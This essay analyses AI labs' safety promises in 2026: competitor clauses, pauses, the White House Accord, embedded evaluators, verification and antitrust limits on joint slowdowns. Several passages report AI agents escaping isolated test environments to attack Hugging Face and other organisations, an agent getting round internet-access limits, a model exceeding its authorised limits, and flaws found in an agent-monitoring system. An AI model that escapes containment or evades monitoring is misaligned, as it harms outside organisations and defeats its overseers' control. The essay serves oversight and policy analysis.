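The Seoul promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model made no exception for competition, but the companies' own frameworks increasingly included one. Promises with such exceptions are conditional commitments, which hold only while rivals do the same or some other stated condition is met.

| Company and date | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
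| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
| Meta, February 2025 | Its thresholds concern dangers that its model would uniquely make possible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor |

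Meta's version has a similar effect, though it does not mention rivals directly. If a competitor has already released a model that gives a terrorist the same help, Meta's model is no longer the only one that makes the attack possible. xAI's final framework relies mainly on test scores, such as an answer rate below one in 20 on restricted questions about weapons. A company can loosen this kind of promise by changing the test.

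OpenAI's clause is the clearest. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also stay more protective than the other developer's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change.

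The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard achieves little once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is plausible for misuse, because OpenAI's refusal to write a computer virus will not stop a criminal who can download an unguarded model that writes one. It is much less plausible for loss of control. When a lab's agents escape their test environment and attack other computers, the attack does the same harm however careless the lab's rivals are.

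Small additions to the danger can also accumulate. If one unguarded model gives a terrorist group a 10 per cent chance of success and each further one adds a percentage point, five more labs releasing one each could raise the chance to 15 per cent, though each could call its own contribution minor.

The usual objection to competitor clauses is that they let the least careful company set the standard. Suppose two labs block 95 per cent of attempts to misuse their models and a third blocks 40 per cent. If the first two only had to stay ahead of the third, both could drop to 41 per cent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out that drop if OpenAI applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

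A competitor clause can also deter rivals from cutting safety, as tit for tat does, though the public again bears part of the penalty. This deterrent works only if labs know what will trigger a response, and they could easily disagree about what counts as "comparable safeguards".

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 went further. Its original 2023 policy promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. The new policy promised regular risk reports and public plans for safety work, but dropped the pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

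Under the new condition, the promise applies when a pause would least hurt Anthropic's competitive position. A lab far ahead of its rivals can stop for two months and still be first, but a lab two weeks ahead would lose its lead, and the earlier sections suggest that labs are most tempted to cut their tests short when the race is that close. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. But if it was never going to pause in a close race, rivals are better off knowing that now than relying on the 2023 promise and finding out during the race.

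A conditional promise can also encourage rivals to do more. For example, a lab could promise to delay its next model by two months if every other frontier lab agreed to do the same, and say in advance what evidence it would accept. It would risk little, since it wouldn't have to delay unless the others agreed. In a stag hunt, such promises could be enough to move everyone to the better outcome. The clauses in the table only let a company do less when a rival does less, without requiring it to match a rival that does more.

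### The exchange of 12 September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

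The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack. Executives called for faster testing in company emails seen by the newspaper, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI also faces a class action over the incident.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that labs accept embedded evaluators and agree on common standards and limits to the speed of progress. He also proposed that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay on 12 September.

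Only two of the four leaders promised to act. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic "unilaterally" to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

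Musk and Hassabis endorsed a policy without committing their companies to anything. On Hawley's account of trust, rivals would therefore have no reason to feel betrayed if Google or Musk's company carried on as before. Altman did make a commitment, at least about evaluators, so rivals would have reason to feel betrayed if his company broke it. He also agreed that labs should slow down, but that didn't amount to a commitment because he named no model, date or length of delay.

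The pledge on evaluators has had mixed results. After Amodei's second essay, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on the blog thezvi that both labs were doing good by letting evaluators in but were not giving them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This is one critic's judgement, but it fits the pattern of the 2023 commitments. A lab can easily announce that it has admitted an evaluator, and outsiders can easily confirm it. Giving the evaluator full access is harder for the lab, and outsiders can't see whether it has done so.

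### What the labs paused and what it cost

The first notable delay of 2026 came in the spring, before the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public use because of safety concerns. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic first gave access only to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks, and in June Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had added another 150 organisations. The delay probably cost Anthropic less than a full pause would have, because it gave up sales to the public but kept some of its most valuable customers.

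OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. In late September, after an agent got round limits on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. It promised to resume only when confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

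Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Berkowitz describes this as the end of hopes for a blockbuster offering. It may have been a large sacrifice, though OpenAI was under investigation and facing a lawsuit, and could have had other reasons to wait. Anthropic went public in November.

Anthropic's August measures resembled OpenAI's. It stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress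 on security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued.

The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It began a trial in which researchers must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve the next generation, except for safety and security work.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. If the usual gap is three months, the delay uses up half of it. But Anthropic still had new products to sell. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). The same article reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 5 per cent on the day of the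 announcement. Investors therefore do not seem to have expected a heavy loss, though one day's trading after a volatile first week is weak evidence.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

It is hard to find a case in which one lab paused because another had. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in August, but each was dealing with its own accidents. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after its chief executive called for a slower pace. Google announced the first of its Gemini 4 models during OpenAI's September pause, and according to Freedom Bunker it released four between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have tested them all carefully, though, and a lab can slow its research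 while releasing models it has already trained. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they meant to slow down rather than stop.

These pauses were therefore closer to one-sided restraint than to reciprocity. In the stag hunt, they correspond to testing while a rival may be skipping tests. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some of this disadvantage, which is evidence of real concern, fear of another accident, or both. But there is reason to doubt that they will keep accepting it if Google gains customers in the meantime.

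Anthropic's waiting period suggests how long a lab will wait if its competitors don't. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, but his own company volunteered to wait 14. These positions are consistent, because a lab falls behind only if it waits alone.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long claimed that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. On this view, a lab that adopts a good practice can use the market to spread it. Amodei says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once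 a few candidates have done so.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies follow their rivals in making safety promises. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI also matched a pledge on evaluators in less than three hours. But rivals can also follow each other in weakening their promises. Anthropic's framework of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards in response to a rival, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added similar conditions within six months. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they were copying Anthropic or responding to the same pressure.

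Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that Anthropic has to build competitive models to influence its rivals, and this competition pushes them to go faster as well as to be more careful. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's own standards are far too low, as he believes they are. He also points out that a lab in second place can set an example too. He has a milder doubt about the job candidates, who may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

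Whether the strategy has reduced the danger depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. Its example was a gain if the other labs would have moved just as fast anyway, but if its models made them hurry, better safety reports may not make up for the lost time. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it has not.

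### The White House Accord

The third set of joint promises came on 29 September 2026, at a meeting with President Trump. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* names the signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" but is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The group is much smaller than the earlier ones and does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which signed in both 2023 and 2024.

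Each company promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

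The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm.

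The Accord contains no request that companies slow down, and it sets no level of danger at which they must stop. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company that intended its controls to be weak could pass. The Accord is still more practical than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it specifies who inside and outside each company should do the checking.

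The government then added some pressure. In mid-October the White House task force on superintelligence began work and told labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December officials met representatives of the signatories, and the White House announced the first deadlines, which CNA (2026) sets out:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
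|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines help because in January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor, and a failure to answer will be a reason to doubt that it has one. The answer will reveal less about the auditor's quality or findings, because the announced terms do not require companies to publish the results. The wording is weakest on the board committee, whose members could in principle tell a chief executive to delay a launch.

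Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, suit the companies that sign them, and allow the public to check them. The Accord is now fairly specific because it sets deadlines. It suits its signatories less well, since Nvidia mainly sells chips but accepted the same four layers as OpenAI. It is also hard for the public to check, which was the main weakness of the 2023 commitments.

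Another arrangement from 2026 is even harder to check, because a company that has not seen its rules cannot tell whether rivals are following them. In August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others to clear up confusion about rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules would stay private and that smaller labs were unhappy about it.

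### Which promises the companies kept

Companies have most often kept promises that required little of them and had a visible result and a deadline. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments reported what their models could do. Several large companies that had no safety framework in January 2025 published one just before the Paris deadline. Even xAI, which was late, had a draft ready for the summit. Publishing a document takes little effort, and failing to publish one is embarrassing and easy to notice.

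AI companies were worst at keeping safety promises that took resources they needed to compete, such as computing power for safety research or time before a launch. Keeping a promise to pause would have put a company at the greatest disadvantage, and Anthropic changed its promise before a close race could test it. Some companies technically kept a promise by rewriting it before they would have broken it, and a count of broken promises would miss these cases.

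This pattern partly reflects how people judge the companies. Outsiders can confirm visible actions, so visible promises look better kept than hidden ones. A lab that had excellent security but published nothing about it would score badly in the study by Wang and colleagues. But if the accounts are right, this cannot explain OpenAI's failure to deliver promised computing power, the reports that arrived after the launch or the incomplete access for evaluators.

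The pauses of 2026 do not fit the pattern either. The companies gave something up by pausing, and mostly had not promised in advance to do so. The pauses followed serious accidents, while voters and legislators were paying attention. This suggests that a frightened lab will sometimes do more than it has promised, but not that it will do so once the attention fades. Amodei himself has proposed legislation and says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

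Rivals can plan around a pause only if they know about it beforehand. A lab would have to say which test result or incident would make it stop, for how long, and who outside the company could confirm that it had stopped. Anthropic's delay until January meets part of this standard because it has a start date and a minimum length. But if work quietly started at a data centre in December, a competitor would notice only if someone it trusted were inside.

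## How can outsiders check that a lab is keeping its word?

When a lab promises to test a model or report its accidents, the lab itself is usually the one that tells the public whether it did so. Rivals and regulators therefore need verification, a way to check whether a lab is keeping a commitment without relying on its word. Verification can deter cheating without catching every breach. In the earlier example of two patient labs, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the rival had a one-in-nine chance of discovering a skipped test.

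### What a reviewer needs to see

Labs mostly make promises about tests, safeguards, training runs and incidents. For each kind of promise, the table lists the evidence a reviewer would need and what a competitor could learn from it.

| Claim to check | Evidence a reviewer needs | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab ran the promised tests before release | Dated logs of every test, including failures, and proof that the tested model is the one on sale | What the next model can do and when it will launch |
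| Its safeguards work | The monitoring code and records of what it missed | How to build similar safeguards, or how to get round them |
| A training run kept to its stated size and purpose | Records of chip use, training data and code | How the lab trains its models so efficiently |
| It reported every serious incident | System logs, staff messages and private interviews | What the lab was working on when things went wrong |

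Labs often most want to keep secret the evidence that would best reassure their rivals. They can test each other's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, because any customer can use those. For unreleased models, they need a third party who reads the evidence and shares only the conclusions, and everyone then has to trust that third party.

An outside reviewer is more likely to catch a broken promise if the reviewer, rather than the lab, chooses what to check. Suppose a lab owes 40 safety tests in a year and skips four. A reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If the lab skips only one test, the chance is still 25 per cent. If the lab picks the ten, the chance may be zero, because the lab can pick only tests it ran.

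### Why published reports cannot settle it

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it describes the dangers of its models and argues that those dangers are acceptable. In its February 2026 report, it argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

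In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News). Anthropic's public statement may have been defensible, but it would have given readers the wrong impression.

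METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had little basis for raising that possibility.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators had little access until recently. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies. The table compares four of these arrangements. Redwood Research is an AI safety non-profit, and Apollo Research studies whether models deceive or work against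 their developers.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two researchers | A team from METR | Six | Six |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October | Announced on 15 October as continuing access | Four months, announced on 16 November |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Test scores of unreleased models, training records and interviews, though Anthropic could decline requests | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Material on agreed claims, models and periods, and approved employees |
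| Right to publish | A broad summary only | Yes | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Yes, two reports |
| Lab's right to redact | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined passages | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to disclose redactions | No | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | Yes, and to question them publicly | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions |

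CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a review in which two external researchers found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked those fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report that the public has not seen.

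The right to disclose redactions is the biggest improvement on that pilot. A lab can still hide the details, but the evaluator can say that something was left out. Without that right, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator found nothing wrong or had to omit a problem.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gave its other three assessors different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That work could make the models safer, but a firm hired mainly to help OpenAI's staff is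 not well placed to tell a rival whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

Anthropic gives some evaluators much less access and freedom to publish than it gives METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels. Evaluators on the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. METR, on the highest level, has similar publication rights and employee-level access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is on the lowest level while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Readers of a favourable review therefore need to know its author's level, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable review by an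 evaluator on the lowest level.

### METR's study of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much outsiders can learn when a lab controls the evidence. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next one sooner, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has safeguards for them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the assessment was separate from the September pledge on embedded evaluators and had begun well before it.

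Anthropic scores its models on an index that combines many benchmark tests. METR estimated that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa explains that it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Different assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

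Besides using the index, METR read internal records and interviewed researchers. Most of its team then judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They gave little weight to polls in which staff said AI made them about 12 times as productive, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

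METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace doubled and the causes simply add up, the other causes alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old pace.

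Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give rivals a roadmap, making the risks worse. METR did not say whether the redactions were justified, but warned that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

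Anthropic's safety reason for the redactions is plausible, since a race becomes more dangerous if everyone learns how to go faster. But the company also has a commercial interest in making the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which reason led to them. It could reduce the doubt by letting a second evaluator read the redacted evidence under the same secrecy rules, or by publishing the evidence once the methods are out of date.

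Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, so readers have some support for the acceleration besides METR's word. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Readers can also see that METR was free to publicly criticize the August report. This is better evidence of its independence than the finding that Anthropic was progressing quickly, because a company about to sell shares might not mind that finding being published.

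Outsiders can say much less about whether the acceleration of AI R&D will continue. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, so a reader who doubts METR's view cannot examine its reasons.

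The study also gives outsiders a baseline for checking whether Anthropic slows down, because it ended a month before Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining until January. METR could show whether progress had slowed by repeating the measurement in the spring of 2027, using the same index and including unreleased models.

### What happened to the September pledges?

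Anthropic promised independent evaluators desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, and 33 days later it gave these to METR's six staff. That is close to what it promised. The main gap is the model's architecture, or basic design, which could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open.

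OpenAI's first phase falls further short. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

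Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule could keep rumours out of Apollo's reports, but interviews are most useful for learning what the records leave out, and that information is the hardest to prove independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

OpenAI says it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The company notes that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent assessment of the company's controls.

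Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord but doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. This seems fair, though Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep the promise by widening access in the next phase. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, thinks the company is quietly abandoning the promise. Renewing the agreements on the same terms would suggest that he is right.

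Less is publicly known about Google, Meta and xAI. In May 2026, METR published a study of what newly trained models could do without permission inside the companies that built them. Google DeepMind and Meta took part, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls it the first systematic study of its kind. xAI has given METR access to models. This helps research, but it does not give rivals a regular way to check the companies' promises. All three companies signed the Accord, so they should have hired an outside auditor by the end of December.

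### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most obvious conflicts, but an evaluator that meets the standard could still fear losing access.

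Critics have questioned METR's funding. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which labs charge for the use of their models. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. This support is valuable to METR, and the labs could withdraw it.

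Another criticism concerns personal ties. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the research centre from which METR later separated. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother, Dario Amodei. The grants do not show that anyone influenced METR's findings, and METR has since criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. Still, a rival that already distrusts Anthropic has reason to want a second evaluator without such ties.

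Accenture, a large consulting company, has a more direct business interest. Anthropic will fund Accenture's AI division, Faculty, to test Anthropic's models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It would be awkward for Accenture to publish evidence that a product it relies on heavily is unsafe.

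*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to do evaluations. This money is an investment, not a fee. Anthropic also says that pooled or government money would be a better source of funding, but that neither exists yet. If several labs paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, no lab could reward a lenient evaluator with more work. The labs could set up such a fund without waiting for a government.

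An evaluator can also have ties to a lab's competitor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it easier to compare them, but AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. An evaluator could reduce that worry by assigning a separate team to each lab, though this takes more people.

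Evaluators are already short of people. Apollo's six researchers will put in at most two person-years of work over four months, while a frontier lab has thousands of employees and trains many models. Small teams can investigate a few questions well but cannot notice everything.

### Audit standards, whistleblowers and chip records

Common audit standards would make it easier to compare labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. If labs used these levels, their rivals would know how thorough an audit had been. But the value of a standard depends on how much access auditors get, and evaluators have so far had to negotiate access with each lab. In October, METR proposed that developers should let evaluators interview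 staff privately and publish their findings promptly, and should disclose any limits on access.

Employees can reveal things that an auditor would not know to ask about. Since January 2026, California has protected some frontier lab employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a skipped test may have less protection. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn, including Korbak, and they later said they were worried it was retreating from its promise on evaluators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more reluctant to speak. Confidential interviews with evaluators would help, but Apollo's terms make these difficult for anyone OpenAI has not approved.

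Checks on computing power would depend less on people. Suppose two labs agree to keep every training run below 10²⁷ calculations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit. An inspector who knows how many chips a lab has can therefore rule out a larger run in the first three months. If the lab also shows that 90 per cent of its chip time went to serving customers, the remaining tenth would need more than three years to reach the limit.

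It is hard to prove what a lab's chips were doing. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the lab's records. This would require tamper-proof chips and a reliable list of who owns them. A lab could also rent chips that the inspectors do not know about. Even perfect records would not measure improvements in training methods. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration at Anthropic, so an inspector who only counted chips would have missed it.

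## Does competition law let labs agree to slow down?

A court may treat labs that agree to slow down as a cartel, although a lab that slows down on its own breaks no competition law. A lab that slows down alone falls behind, so the promises rivals most need from each other are also the ones that carry the most legal risk.

Most frontier labs are American, so the most important law here is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the central US competition (or antitrust) statute. Section 1 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of pacing agreements.

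### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Section 1 applies only if at least two parties agree on something. Suppose Google sees Anthropic delay a model and responds by delaying one of its own. The legal researcher Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts have refused to treat such tacit coordination as a conspiracy. If the two chief executives instead arrange both delays over dinner, they probably have an agreement, even if neither writes anything down.

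Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, so a company that has fixed prices cannot defend itself by showing that the prices were fair.

Agreements between competitors to limit output usually fall into the per se group. Suppose two labs each plan to release a new model in March but agree to wait until September. For six months, their customers have to make do with older models, and neither lab has to cut its prices to keep up with the other. Oil companies that agreed to pump less would gain similarly. The delay may make everyone safer, but a court applying the per se rule would not consider that.

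If the labs lose such a case, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a million customers each proved that the six-month delay cost them $50 a month, their losses would total $300 million and the labs would owe $900 million. Such losses would be hard to prove, but the labs might still spend years in court. State attorneys general can sue too, even if the federal government approves of the pause.

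A court might not apply the per se rule to a safety pause. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply it to limits on televised college football because sports teams have to agree on some rules to have anything to sell, but it still struck down the limits. Labs could argue that judges have no experience of safety pauses and should at least consider their effects. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that follows a failed safety test, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers.

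### Which kinds of cooperation are risky?

The legal risk depends mainly on how much an agreement affects what labs sell and when.

| Form of cooperation | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Anthropic gives OpenAI its test for whether a model will sabotage its overseers | Low |
| Sharing incident reports | OpenAI tells rivals how its agents got out of an isolated test environment | Low, if the report leaves out launch dates, prices and customers |
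| Common release standards | Labs agree that every model must pass a named hacking test before release | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out small rivals or fixes release dates |
| A joint limit on the pace of training | Three labs agree not to start any run above 10²⁷ calculations before July | High |

The conduct in the first two rows resembles an exchange that US agencies have already approved. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats this as a useful template for sharing information about flaws in AI models, but not necessarily for agreements on release timing or the pace of development.

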